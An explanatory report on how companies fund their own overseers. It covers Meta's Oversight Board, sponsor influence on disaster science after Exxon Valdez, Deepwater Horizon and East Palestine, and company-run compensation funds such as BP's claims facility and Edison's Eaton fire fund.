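Between October 2020 and December 2021, the Oversight Board received more than a million appeals and issued 20 decisions, overturning Meta in 14, according to Arab News. It overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it reviewed in 2022. In 2023, it decided 53 cases and overturned Meta in around 90 per cent, according to the Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024).

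The Board deliberately picks hard cases, so these rates do not measure how often Meta gets moderation wrong. Since 2023 the rates have also included summary decisions, in which Meta reverses its original decision after the Board selects a case. Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). Selection alone can therefore lead Meta to reconsider. In 2022 the company found that it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board had shortlisted, a result the Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report* called concerning.

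Few users get this second look. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, about 8,600 for each decision it made. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about several platforms under EU law, handles far more cases than the Board decides. In the year to March 2026 it received over 24,000 disputes, more than half of them eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But its rulings do not bind the platforms, and it started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust.

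Defenders of the Oversight Board reply that, like a supreme court, it is supposed to hear few cases and change the rules for everyone. The Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, gives examples of such changes. Meta now tells users which rule they have supposedly broken and labels some AI-generated images and videos. After the Board criticised a ban on many uses of the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", Meta relaxed the ban, and widely viewed posts containing the word increased by 19.5 per cent. The Board also investigated cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, and Meta then cut the time needed to resolve most of these reviews by 96 per cent.

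The five-year report claims that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. This is probably an overstatement, because the annual report's figure of 74 per cent, published a few months earlier, included recommendations still in progress and those that Meta said it already followed.

Meta's own count of completed recommendations is more generous still. The Board had asked Meta to give researchers who had lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, quick access to its replacement, and to provide a list of those researchers and their waiting times. In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta described a new application portal, refused to share the list and marked the recommendation complete. The Board's count is more reliable than Meta's because the Board asks for proof and does its own checks, but it depends on Meta for much of the evidence.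 Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board says the company’s rules are (slowly) changing* reports that Board members once waited eight months for access to CrowdTangle.

### The limits of advice

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated false claims, and replace it with notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and limited automatic scanning mainly to serious violations. Meta did not need the Oversight Board's permission for these changes, which affected far more posts than all of the Board's decisions combined.

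In April the Board complained that Meta had changed its rules "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about any human rights checks beforehand. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that at the same time the Board issued its first rulings since the changes, some of which still upheld Meta's decisions to leave up controversial posts.

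That November, after the American programme had already changed, Meta did ask the Board for advice on taking user-written notes to other countries. The Board's opinion recommended factors to consider when deciding which countries to leave out.

Critics concluded from the episode that the Board can correct Meta's mistakes but cannot stop a policy change that its owner wants. The Board acknowledged "moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize", according to an AFP report published in Dawn as *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. The Board's defenders can answer that Meta gave up some power voluntarily and that no other large platform has done the same. Giving the Board a veto over the rules would also raise a new objection, because a small, unelected panel would then control what billions of people can post.

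### Funding and influence in 2026

In March 2026, Meta still called the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Two weeks later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases. One option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to work for other platforms.

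In May the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep it running through 2028 and would continue to refer difficult cases. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, notes that the amount was not public. The announcement removed the immediate threat but did not settle what happens after 2028. The trust protects members from punishment for a particular ruling, but it protects them less if Meta loses interest in the Board.

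The Board's remit has nevertheless grown. In 2026 it began a trial of reviewing Meta's decisions to disable accounts, which users often complain about, and in June it raised due-process concerns about how the company does this. In September it ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos, one of which misrepresented a British politician's views on immigration.

In October the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that they asked why Meta's cross-check programme had not covered the accounts. The Board had made 32 recommendations about the programme, several of which Meta had adopted.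 The co-chairs made their criticism in a public statement, not a ruling, so Meta was not obliged to act on it.

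## Paying for the science after a disaster

A company that causes a disaster often pays the scientists who measure the damage, even though their findings can affect how much it owes, how long it must keep cleaning up and whether the public accepts its account of the harm. Meta has a similar conflict of interest because it pays for the panel that reviews its decisions.

A sponsor can shape these findings without anyone faking data. It has at least five opportunities:

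- The question. A company can pay for research on the points that help it and ignore the rest. The sabotage study that Union Carbide commissioned after Bhopal dealt with how water got into the tank, which was not the only thing that needed explaining.
- The baseline. Scientists measure harm against what would have been there otherwise. If they compare a polluted site with one that was unhealthy anyway, the damage looks small.
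- The sites and dates. A few samples, or samples from after the worst has passed, can miss real harm.
- Access to data. A contract can prevent other scientists from checking the results.
- Publication. A sponsor can release reassuring results and hold back the others.

A government agency or a victim's lawyer can use the same opportunities to make the damage look larger.

### Mussels in Prince William Sound

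After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, Exxon paid for a large study of the shoreline in Prince William Sound. A council of federal and state trustees paid for another, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) ran a third. Peterson, McDonald and colleagues (2001), in *Sampling design begets conclusions*, compared the designs of these studies. All three covered sheltered rocky shores, but their findings on mussels there differed.

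| | Exxon's study | Trustees' study | NOAA's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one sample | 0.031 m² | 0.10 or 0.40 m² | 0.25 m² |
| Samples at each height on a site | 3 | 6 | 5 to 10 |
| Sampling dates | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total area of middle shore sampled in one year | 1.36 m² (1990) | About 60 m² (1990) | About 35 m² (1992) |
| Effect on mussels | None detected | Generally fewer at oiled sites | Generally fewer at oiled sites |

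Life on these shores is patchy, so a small sample may land on a dense cluster of mussels or on bare rock. With few samples, chance differences between sites are large and can hide a real decline. Exxon's study had little statistical power, meaning it had a low probability of detecting a real effect.

The total areas exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the other two studies included visual estimates of how much rock each species covered, which are cruder than scraping the rock and counting what comes off. If only scrapings are included, the trustees' scientists still sampled about nine times as much middle shore as Exxon's.

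The baseline also differed. Exxon's scientists picked their unoiled comparison sites at random from across the sound. The oil had mostly come ashore on islands, but some of the comparison sites were near mainland glaciers, where cloudy, fresh meltwater leaves little shore life. Three of the four comparison sites for pebble and gravel beaches were close to glaciers, so an oiled beach could look healthy by comparison. The trustees' scientists made the same mistake in 1989, which suggests that it didn't require bad intentions. They then redesigned their study to match each oiled site with a similar unoiled one nearby.

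Exxon's scientists reported one estimate that sheltered rocky shores were 97 per cent recovered by 1990. They based it on the share of their tests on whole communities of plants and animals that had found no significant effect. This treats a failure to detect harm as evidence of recovery. If the oil had damaged every site and each test had a 20 per cent chance of detecting the damage, about 80 per cent of the tests would find nothing, and the same reasoning would put recovery at about 80 per cent.

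A single survey also can't show whether a shore recovered or was barely harmed by the oil, and it misses delayed effects. NOAA's scientists kept returning and saw rockweed, a seaweed that shelters many animals, grow back at oiled sites and then die off again in the mid-1990s. The plants there were mostly the same age, which may explain why they died together.

Peterson and colleagues ranked the studies on 15 design decisions that affected their power, and Exxon's ranked below the trustees' on 12. However, the trustees' council helped pay for this comparison, and two of its four authors had worked on the trustees' study. The trustees also had a financial interest. *Survey design, statistical analysis, and basis for statistical inferences in coastal habitat* states that the trustees' results were meant to support a claim for damages.

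*Comparison of two shoreline assessment programs conducted for the Exxon Valdez* notes that the trustees' study concentrated on moderately and heavily oiled sites, which made an effect easier to find. Exxon's design was supposed to represent the whole affected shoreline, including lightly oiled areas. Studying the whole shoreline is reasonable and should show less harm on average, but it does not justify the 97 per cent figure.

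Not all the research Exxon funded was reassuring. Another study it paid for, in the Gulf of Alaska, found larger and more consistent harm than the study in Prince William Sound, even though the oil had weathered for one to eight weeks before arriving. The Gulf study sampled about seven times as much shore for each type of habitat and apparently avoided the problem with glaciers. Its design probably explains part of the difference in results, but it also took place a year earlier, when there had been less time for recovery.

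NOAA's results were awkward for more than one side. The agency attributed most of the loss of life on rocky shores to the clean-up, in which crews washed beaches with high-pressure hot water, rather than to the oil itself.

Later research suggests that Exxon's early estimate of recovery was too optimistic. edie's *Exxon Valdez oil continues to pollute, 13 years later* reports that a government laboratory surveyed 96 beaches, most chosen at random from those moderately or heavily oiled, and found oil remaining. Peterson, Rice and colleagues concluded in *Long-Term Ecosystem Response to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* that toxic oil below the surface had continued to affect wildlife and had delayed recovery.

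### Exxon's research on juries

In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the spill. While it appealed, Exxon paid for academic research on how juries set such awards. The sociologist William Freudenburg, whom the company approached, recalled in *Seeding Science, Courting Conclusions* (2005) that a company representative said Exxon wanted an article in a respected journal that it could cite in its appeal. If his account is right, Exxon chose the question with its appeal in mind, though that doesn't mean it told the researchers what to find.

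Some of the research was substantial. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman gave hypothetical cases to more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries. Each person chose an award alone before the jury agreed on one together. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' individual choices. This finding helped Exxon argue that large awards were unpredictable. But the jurors knew that no one would have to pay, and they did not sit through a trial.

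An appeals court had halved the award to $2.5 billion by the time the case reached the Supreme Court as *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*. In June 2008 the Supreme Court cut it to about $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. Justice David Souter cited the mock-jury research in footnote 17 of the court's opinion, but wrote that because Exxon had paid for part of it, "we decline to rely on it". A lawyer involved in the case expected the footnote to become "the great mystery footnote of the decade" (Mauro 2008, *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case*).

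Exxon still got most of what it wanted. The court also considered punitive awards too unpredictable, but it based its limit largely on data from real verdicts.

Rejecting research because of who paid for it is crude. The funding is a good reason to examine the methods and ask about unpublished results, but other researchers could repeat these experiments to check the results. Judges seldom have the time or training to evaluate the research themselves, so ignoring it was cautious. But if courts reject research whose sponsor is known, companies have a reason to hide their funding.

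### BP's two kinds of contract

In July 2010, soon after BP stopped the flow of oil from its well in the Gulf of Mexico, the Mobile Press-Register and the BBC reported that the company had been offering consulting contracts to local scientists. The work would help BP respond to the government's assessment of the damage. Scientists who signed could not publish their research or discuss the data for at least three years, or until the government gave final approval to a restoration plan. They also had to take instructions from BP's lawyers.

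BP tried to hire the whole marine sciences department at the University of South Alabama. The department's head, Bob Shipp, said it would not accept restrictions on its data. BP said it did not restrict academics from speaking about scientific data, but that statement is hard to reconcile with the reported terms.

Confidentiality is common when both sides expect a lawsuit. After the Exxon Valdez spill, government scientists also had to keep results secret while the claims were pending. But a company that hires many local experts can leave fewer of them free to advise anyone else. Secrecy harms the public more after a disaster than in an ordinary commercial dispute, because scientists can't collect the missing data later.

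BP's Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI) worked very differently. BP promised it $500 million over ten years in May 2010, about a month after the explosion. GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* set out the division of power between BP, a board of scientists and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states:

1. BP and the Alliance each appointed half the board's members.
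2. The board decided which research to fund, independently of BP.
3. BP could veto changes to the general research themes. It also shared approval of the calls for proposals with the Alliance.
4. Researchers could publish their results without BP's permission and had to make their data public.

The amended contract, GoMRI's *Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative Master Research Agreement* (2011), included a separate policy on intellectual property and publications. *From Disaster to Understanding*, the programme's own history, says the central premise was to keep both BP and the Gulf states' governors from influencing grants or publications.

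Some evidence suggests that the protection for publications held. In laboratory experiments funded by GoMRI, Sara Kleindienst and colleagues (2015) found that chemical dispersants can suppress microbes that break down oil. BP had used large amounts of dispersant on the spill, so it would not have wanted this result.

It is harder to tell whether BP influenced which questions scientists asked. Its powers over themes and calls for proposals applied before studies were funded, and influence at that stage is hard to trace because unfunded studies leave no results to examine. The board also didn't control the first $40 million, which BP announced as fast-track grants before the agreement existed. These included $10 million each to the Florida Institute of Oceanography and the National Institutes of Health, according to BP (2010). The early grants did get scientists into the Gulf while there was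 still fresh oil to study.

### Air tests in East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in the village of East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later, officials who feared an explosion had crews open five tank cars of vinyl chloride, which can cause cancer, and burn the contents. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the burn had been unnecessary. It also criticised the railway and its contractors for failing to pass on the vinyl chloride manufacturer's view that an explosion was unlikely.

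Norfolk Southern hired CTEH, a toxicology consultancy, to test the air, including in people's homes. In a video that month, Norfolk Southern (2023) said CTEH's data did not indicate "any short- or long-term risks". The Nation's *In East Palestine, Norfolk Southern Hired a Company With a Long History* reports that even the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described CTEH's monitors as independent, although the railway had chosen and paid the company.

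ProPublica's *Company Contracted by Norfolk Southern Knows Who Pays the Bills* (2023) describes a resident who moved her mother back home the same day that testers with a hand-held machine reported no harmful chemicals. She had not realised that the testers worked for a contractor hired by Norfolk Southern. Independent experts told ProPublica that such results did not prove a home was safe. One of them, Erin Haynes of the University of Kentucky, said the tests were too short and could not detect the full range of dangerous chemicals.

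An EPA supervisor told CBS News that an agency employee or contractor had been present in every home CTEH entered. That makes it less likely that CTEH misreported the readings. It doesn't address Haynes's objection, which was about what the machines could measure and for how long.

The first independent evidence on outdoor air largely supported the official account. For *Air Pollutant Patterns and Human Health Risk following the East Palestine, Ohio* (2023), Oladeji, Saitas and colleagues drove a mobile laboratory around the area on 20 and 21 February. *Mobile air monitoring to identify volatile organic compound distributions and potential hazard* reports that average levels of vinyl chloride, benzene and two related chemicals were below those that would cause concern over longer exposures. Texas A&M (2023), one of the universities involved, presented the data as confirming the EPA's finding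 on air quality. However, the team also found raised levels of acrolein, an irritant, and took its measurements two weeks after the burn.

The safety of indoor air remained in dispute. Hennen reported that the railway cited 340 home tests as showing no health risk. Andrew Whelton, an engineer at Purdue University, objected that no public data showed the air inside buildings was safe, and said his team had found at least one building still contaminated in May. The EPA's regional head, Debra Shore, defended the decision to let people return by pointing to the agency's extensive air monitoring, according to The Allegheny Front. But outdoor monitors can't show whether chemicals have lingered in a building.

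The railway also claimed more about long-term risks than the evidence supported. A later review, *Identifying the known and unknown health hazard information for chemical disasters*, examined 22 chemicals that might have been involved. It found that eight high-priority ones irritated the skin and eyes, consistent with residents' symptoms, and that five could cause cancer in people or animals. It recommended new research on 12 combinations of a chemical and a health effect.

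### What researchers had found by 2026

In *Urinary Metabolites of Volatile Organic Compounds in a Subset of East Palestine*, Haynes, Hilbert and colleagues (2026) tested urine samples given in July 2023 by 19 non-smokers living near the site for HEMA, a substance the body makes from vinyl chloride. They detected it in 14 of the 19, but in none of 13 non-smokers from Marietta, a similar Ohio town. At the same detection limit, about 5 per cent of non-smokers in a national survey had it.

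The difference is striking, but the study was small and the cause is uncertain. Only one of the 14 residents had enough HEMA for the laboratory to measure accurately. The body also makes HEMA from two other industrial chemicals, although the researchers found no known source of either nearby. Because the body clears such substances within days, a positive test in July would point to recent exposure rather than to what people breathed during the fire.

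The researchers also tested four of their own staff. Two had HEMA on arrival, and all four had it two days later, one at a higher level than any resident. Vinyl chloride may still have been present in the village, or the HEMA may have come from something unrelated to the derailment. The results support more monitoring but don't show that the derailment made anyone ill.

Hurt's *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain* (2026) reports that blood samples from five months after the derailment showed a stronger inflammatory response than average, but notes that causation remains unproven. Norfolk Southern's chief executive, Mark George, said the company had "fulfilled every single commitment" but declined to discuss residents' illnesses. A longer study led by the University of Kentucky was still recruiting in September 2026, according to Morning Journal's *Participants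 still sought for East Palestine health study* (2026).

Public funding removes the railway's influence, but it does not guarantee good data. ABC News' *EPA response to 2023 Ohio train derailment will be investigated* (2026) reports that the EPA's inspector general opened an investigation in October 2026 into whether the agency had enough data to tell residents they were safe. Residents had pressed for an investigation, and so had Vice President JD Vance and the EPA's administrator, whose request focused on the previous administration. EPA (2026) also disclosed that it had acted against a government contractor whose groundwater sampling at the site in late 2025 failed to meet quality standards.

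### Evidence from medicine

Disasters produce too few studies for anyone to calculate how much sponsorship changes the results on average, but medicine has many more. Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that each compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. They wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

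Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The estimate for results about harmful side effects was 1.37, but its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have had an effect in either direction.

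The usual checks for bias did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company might also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Part of the gap could have a cause other than bias, if companies tend to sponsor trials of products that already look promising.

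The figure of 1.27 should not be applied to oil spills or air tests. Drug trials usually assign treatments at random, whereas disaster researchers cannot randomize exposure and have to choose a baseline themselves, which may leave more room for a sponsor's influence. But after a spill, a government or a group of victims often has the money and motive to challenge the company's results, as the trustees did in Alaska.

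The lesson that quality checks can miss problems probably applies to other cases too. Exxon's scientists chose their comparison sites in a way that would have passed a checklist that rewards random sampling, and finding the problem required someone who knew where the glaciers were.

### Whether companies should pay

Companies can reply that they should pay for research their accidents make necessary, and this is a strong argument. If BP had paid nothing, taxpayers would have paid for the research or much of it would not have been done. A rule against company money would also let a careless firm avoid one of the expenses it caused.

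But a company can pay for research without choosing the scientists or the questions. Exxon's civil settlement funded *Monitoring Recovery Following EVOS* (1993), the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's plan for tracking the recovery in Alaska. After Deepwater Horizon, $500 million from criminal settlements went into a 30-year endowment for a research programme run by the National Academies. BP promised GoMRI the same amount, but it has no power over the National Academies programme's research themes. Such arrangements do not remove every conflict of interest, since trustees who have claimed large damages may not want to find that the damage was small.

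Settlements also take time. BP agreed to its criminal settlement in November 2012, more than two years after the spill, whereas its voluntary fund was making grants within months. Evidence can disappear quickly. By the time Haynes's team collected urine in East Palestine, it was too late to learn how much vinyl chloride residents had absorbed in February. An industry could avoid the delay by paying into an independent research fund before any accident, although careful firms would then help pay to study damage caused by careless ones.

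## Company-funded compensation

Companies also pay the people harmed by their disasters, often through a voluntary fund that makes offers before any court decides what the company owes. Victims get money sooner, and in return the company usually wants them to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue.

### How a voluntary fund works

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, opened a fund in October 2025 for victims of that January's Eaton fire near Los Angeles. Southern California Edison's *Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program Protocol* (2025) sets out the terms:

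1. **Eligibility.** Edison accepts owners and tenants of damaged properties, people with physical injuries and the estates of people who died. Insurers and public bodies cannot claim, and nor can businesses that had no premises in the area.
2. **Proof.** Claimants submit a form and a fixed list of documents. Everyone who owned or lived in a home, apart from rent-paying tenants, must join a single claim.
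3. **Formula.** Edison estimates the financial loss, deducts some of the claimant's insurance, and adds fixed sums for suffering and a premium for settling directly. In its draft terms, a 1,500-square-foot home that burned down earned $900,000 for rebuilding and a $200,000 premium, plus $100,000 for each adult and $50,000 for each child. A couple with two children would have received $1.4 million before any deduction for insurance.
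4. **Offer.** Edison promises an offer within 90 days of a complete claim. Claimants who think it is too low can ask for a detailed review, which takes up to nine months and cannot reduce the offer. They cannot negotiate or appeal.
5. **Deadline and release.** Claims were due by 30 November 2026. Anyone who accepts an offer signs a full release, and anyone who refuses can still sue.

Edison decides all claims itself. It hired Kenneth Feinberg and Camille Biros, who have run many such funds, to help design the rules.

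### Why a victim might accept much less than a court could award

Suppose a fund offers a claimant 100 now. If she sues instead, she has a 40 per cent chance of winning 400 in five years, and her lawyers would keep a third of any award.

- If she wins, she keeps about 267.
- A 40 per cent chance of 267 is worth about 107 on average.
- She has to wait five years for it. At 8 per cent a year, 107 in five years is worth about 73 today.

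The offer is better than the lawsuit, even though a court might award four times as much. She would do better by suing only if her chance of winning were above about 55 per cent.

The company gains too, because a lawsuit would cost it 160 on average, or about 109 in today's money, plus its own legal fees. Both sides can gain because the claimant's lawyers no longer take a third of the payout.

But the company could have offered 80, and she would still have been better off accepting. A claimant about to lose her home may also value money today far more than money later. If she discounts future money at 20 per cent a year, the same lawsuit is worth only about 43 to her now, so the people in most urgent need have the least power to hold out. The calculation also assumes that she knows her chances, but early in a case the company usually knows much more than she does about what its own records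 would show.

### BP's $20 billion

BP's fund was only partly voluntary, because the Oil Pollution Act required the company to set up a process for paying short-term losses from the Deepwater Horizon spill. BP began paying on 3 May 2010, 13 days after the explosion. By late August its own claims office had paid about $399 million to more than 30,000 claimants, according to BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012).

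On 16 June President Obama announced that BP would put $20 billion into a trust over four years, in addition to the money it had promised for research. The trust would compensate individuals, businesses and governments, including for damage to natural resources. Feinberg, who had run the federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, would handle private claims through a new body, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility.

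The facility opened on 23 August. For three months it took applications for emergency payments, which required less paperwork than later claims and did not require claimants to sign a release of legal claims. It paid more than $2.5 billion in emergency payments to over 169,000 claimants. Reviewers used a claimant's best recent earnings, adjusted for the season, to estimate what the person would have earned without the spill, then subtracted what they had actually earned.

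From December 2010, claimants had three options:

- **Quick payment.** Anyone who had already received money from the facility could take a final $5,000, or $25,000 for a business, without further proof. They had to sign a release.
- **Interim payment.** The facility paid for documented past losses, normally no more than once a quarter, and required no release.
- **Final payment.** The facility paid for documented past losses and expected future ones, in return for a release.

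The releases protected every company that might be liable for the spill, not only BP.

Eligibility depended mainly on a claimant's location and type of business. The facility presumed that the spill had caused the losses of most businesses close to the shore. Businesses in nearby counties had to show that their revenue trend was better before the spill than after it. Those further away also needed a document from the time that linked their loss to the spill, as did some individuals. Only 2.8 per cent of the individuals and 11.3 per cent of the businesses that needed such a document provided it.

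By the end of 2011 the facility had paid more than $6.2 billion to over 220,000 claimants and turned down about 60 per cent of those who applied. Many of the rejected claims were probably weak, since people from all 50 states and 39 foreign countries had applied for a share of the $20 billion. But the facility also denied 54 per cent of claims for losses close to the shore.

### The quick payments

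The quick payments were controversial because nobody yet knew how long the damage would last. Claims Journal (2010) reports that, for this reason, the attorneys general of several Gulf states urged people to evaluate final offers carefully. In February 2011, the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) reminded Feinberg that it had pressed him to keep making interim payments, which left claimants free to sue.

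By that month more than 86,000 claimants had signed releases, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Claims Fund Placed Under Judicial Oversight* (2011). By August more than 120,000 had taken quick payments, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Feinberg urges Barbier to reject call for special master*. Feinberg's lawyer defended the quick payments as "almost presumptively payable", which was an advantage for claimants without records, such as a deckhand paid in cash.

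Critics thought the facility was pressing people to take small sums and give up larger claims, according to Inside Climate News' *BP Fund Has Paid Out $5B to Gulf Spill Victims*. Plaintiffs' lawyers complained that only 36 per cent of claimants had received anything. They noted that the average interim payment to a business was $25,249, almost exactly the quick-payment amount, Courthouse News reported. They suspected that many of these interim payments were really quick payments made in exchange for releases.

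### Whether Feinberg was independent of BP

The White House had promised an independent claims process, but BP paid Feinberg's law firm $850,000 a month, CBS News reported. After Louisiana's attorney general questioned the arrangement, Feinberg asked Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics expert, for an opinion. Gillers, who was charging $950 an hour, wrote that Feinberg was "not subject to [BP's] direction or control", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2010).

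In February 2011, Carl Barbier, the federal judge in charge of the spill lawsuits, told Feinberg to stop describing himself as neutral or fully independent. He explained why in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2011). BP had appointed Feinberg without consulting the claimants or the court. It could audit his firm, had promised to cover the firm's legal liabilities, and would receive the information that claimants submitted. BP could also appeal any award above $500,000. Barbier accepted that BP did not control how Feinberg evaluated individual claims, though he cited reports that BP had ordered the facility to pay one $10 million claim without a review.

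Feinberg's flat monthly fee did not directly reward him for paying victims less. However, after January 2011 BP and his firm had to agree on the fee again each quarter, which gave him a reason to keep BP satisfied. Claimants needed to know about this incentive when deciding whether to sign a release.

### The audit and the court settlement

In July 2011 Feinberg and the attorney general agreed to an outside evaluation, and Congress also required one. The Justice Department chose the accounting firm BDO and directed its work, but the facility paid for it. BDO found no pattern suggesting that the facility had broken its own rules to save money, but it did find errors that had led the facility to underpay or wrongly reject claimants. Almost 7,300 of these claimants received payments or offers totalling more than $64 million, about 1 per cent of what the facility had paid out.

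The audit checked whether Feinberg's staff had followed the rules but did not assess whether those rules were fair. BDO took no position on the demand for documents from the time of the spill, though that demand was one likely reason for the many rejections.

In March 2012, shortly before a trial over liability, BP and the plaintiffs' lawyers agreed to replace the facility with a programme under Barbier's supervision. BP estimated it would pay $7.8 billion. The programme had published formulas, a court-appointed administrator and a right of appeal for claimants. Payments were uncapped except for a $2.3 billion fund for the seafood industry, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012).

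Many claimants also received a premium for future risks and other harms that are hard to measure. A business with a loss of $10,000 and a premium of 2.5 times that amount would get $35,000, less any earlier payments. But the settlement excluded anyone who had signed a release with Feinberg's facility.

The programme eventually awarded more than $12 billion to over 130,000 claimants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order Regarding the Court Supervised Settlement Program*. The average was about $92,000 each, compared with about $28,000 at the facility. The two groups of claimants were different, so the gap does not show how much any one person lost by settling early. BP argued that the court's programme was paying businesses for losses the spill had not caused, but it failed to persuade the courts to undo the settlement. A quick payment was probably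 worse for a business with good records than for someone who could not prove a loss, who did well out of it.

### Other funds

Funds after other disasters have varied greatly in size and in what they asked of victims.

| Disaster | What victims received | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Insurers paid evacuees' living expenses and the lost wages of more than 600 people and families | No release for the emergency money |
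| Rana Plaza, 2013 | About $30 million from clothing brands and other donors | Donations were voluntary, and the fund took until June 2015 to reach its target |
| General Motors ignition switches, 2014–2015 | $594.5 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries | Release required |
| Mariana dam, Brazil, 2015 | The mining companies' Renova Foundation and related measures cost about R$38 billion by 2024, including repairs | Release required for many payments |
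| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | $50 million, or $144,500 for each victim's family | No release |

By 2003, after two decades of lawsuits over Three Mile Island, the nuclear liability insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The emergency money was a small part of that total.

General Motors hired Feinberg after it admitted that a faulty switch could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags. His fund accepted fewer than one in ten of the 4,343 claims. But its terms were generous. It ignored the driver's mistakes and paid for crashes from before GM's 2009 bankruptcy, even though GM could have tried to block lawsuits over those crashes.

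Feinberg also distributed Boeing's money to the victims' families. The payments could make Boeing look more sympathetic but gave it no legal protection, because the families kept their right to sue. Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department set aside another $500 million for the families.

A compensation fund can itself become a source of complaints, as the Renova Foundation did in Brazil. Samarco, a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP, owned the dam at Mariana, whose collapse killed 19 people. An agreement with the authorities created the foundation in 2016, and prosecutors and victims complained for years that it was slow and too close to the companies. In October 2024 the companies and the Brazilian authorities agreed to close it. The settlement committed a further R$132 billion, most of it for public authorities to spend over 20 years. It also offered R$35,000,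 about $6,000, to many people who could not document their losses, again in return for a release.

### Edison's fund after the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. In August 2026 the county fire department concluded that electrical arcing on an idle Edison tower had started it, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). Edison had conceded less than a week earlier that its equipment was probably responsible. By then, its fund had been collecting releases for nine months.

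The fund has paid quickly. Southern California Edison (2026) reports that by 29 July it had offered more than $775 million and paid over $375 million, and that about half of all claims were for smoke, soot or ash rather than burn damage. Later figures come from *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon, 2026), an article for Golden State by two researchers at RAND, a policy institute. By 1 October, the fund had received 5,000 claims and made 2,900 offers, and claimants had accepted about 80 per cent of those offers. Offers took 36 days on average once a claim was substantially complete. After two earlier fires that Edison's equipment caused, it took more than two years just to agree on how to mediate the claims.

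For a destroyed home, Edison calculated an average loss of $1.95 million and paid just over $850,000 of it after deducting insurance. Some interviewees found the initial offers reasonable, while others thought they fell short on rebuilding costs or suffering. In *Fix What You Broke* (Wessels, Copelan and Chen, 2025), survivors had asked Edison to pay them before insurers and government agencies. RAND also checked the model Edison uses to value properties, but *Pre- and Post-Fire Property Values in the Eaton Fire Burn Area* (Dixon, Schell and colleagues, 2025) did not assess whether the resulting offers were favourable. The 80 per cent acceptance rate does not show whether they were, because people who expected a poor offer may never have applied.

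### What victims and the public give up

The best argument for these funds is speed, because a family that needs somewhere to live cannot wait five years for a lawsuit to end. Funds help the many people with small losses who would never find a lawyer willing to sue. About 60 per cent of the claims to Edison's fund were filed without a lawyer. A fund can also treat similar victims alike, whereas lawsuits may reward those with the best lawyers.

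The company sets the amount, and a victim who signs a release early bears the risk that the harm turns out to be worse than expected. Interim payments that don't require a release, like those from BP's facility, avoid much of this problem. But they don't give the company the certainty it wants, which may explain why funds that pay out large sums rarely rely on them alone.

Lawsuits also uncover evidence. Before the BP settlement, lawyers took 311 depositions and the parties produced about 90 million pages of documents. A fund asks victims for their records but does not have to disclose the company's. The General Motors defect became public partly because Brooke Melton's parents sued after she died in a 2010 crash. An engineer working for their lawyer discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. If a fund had settled their claim at the start, other owners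 might have learned of the danger later.

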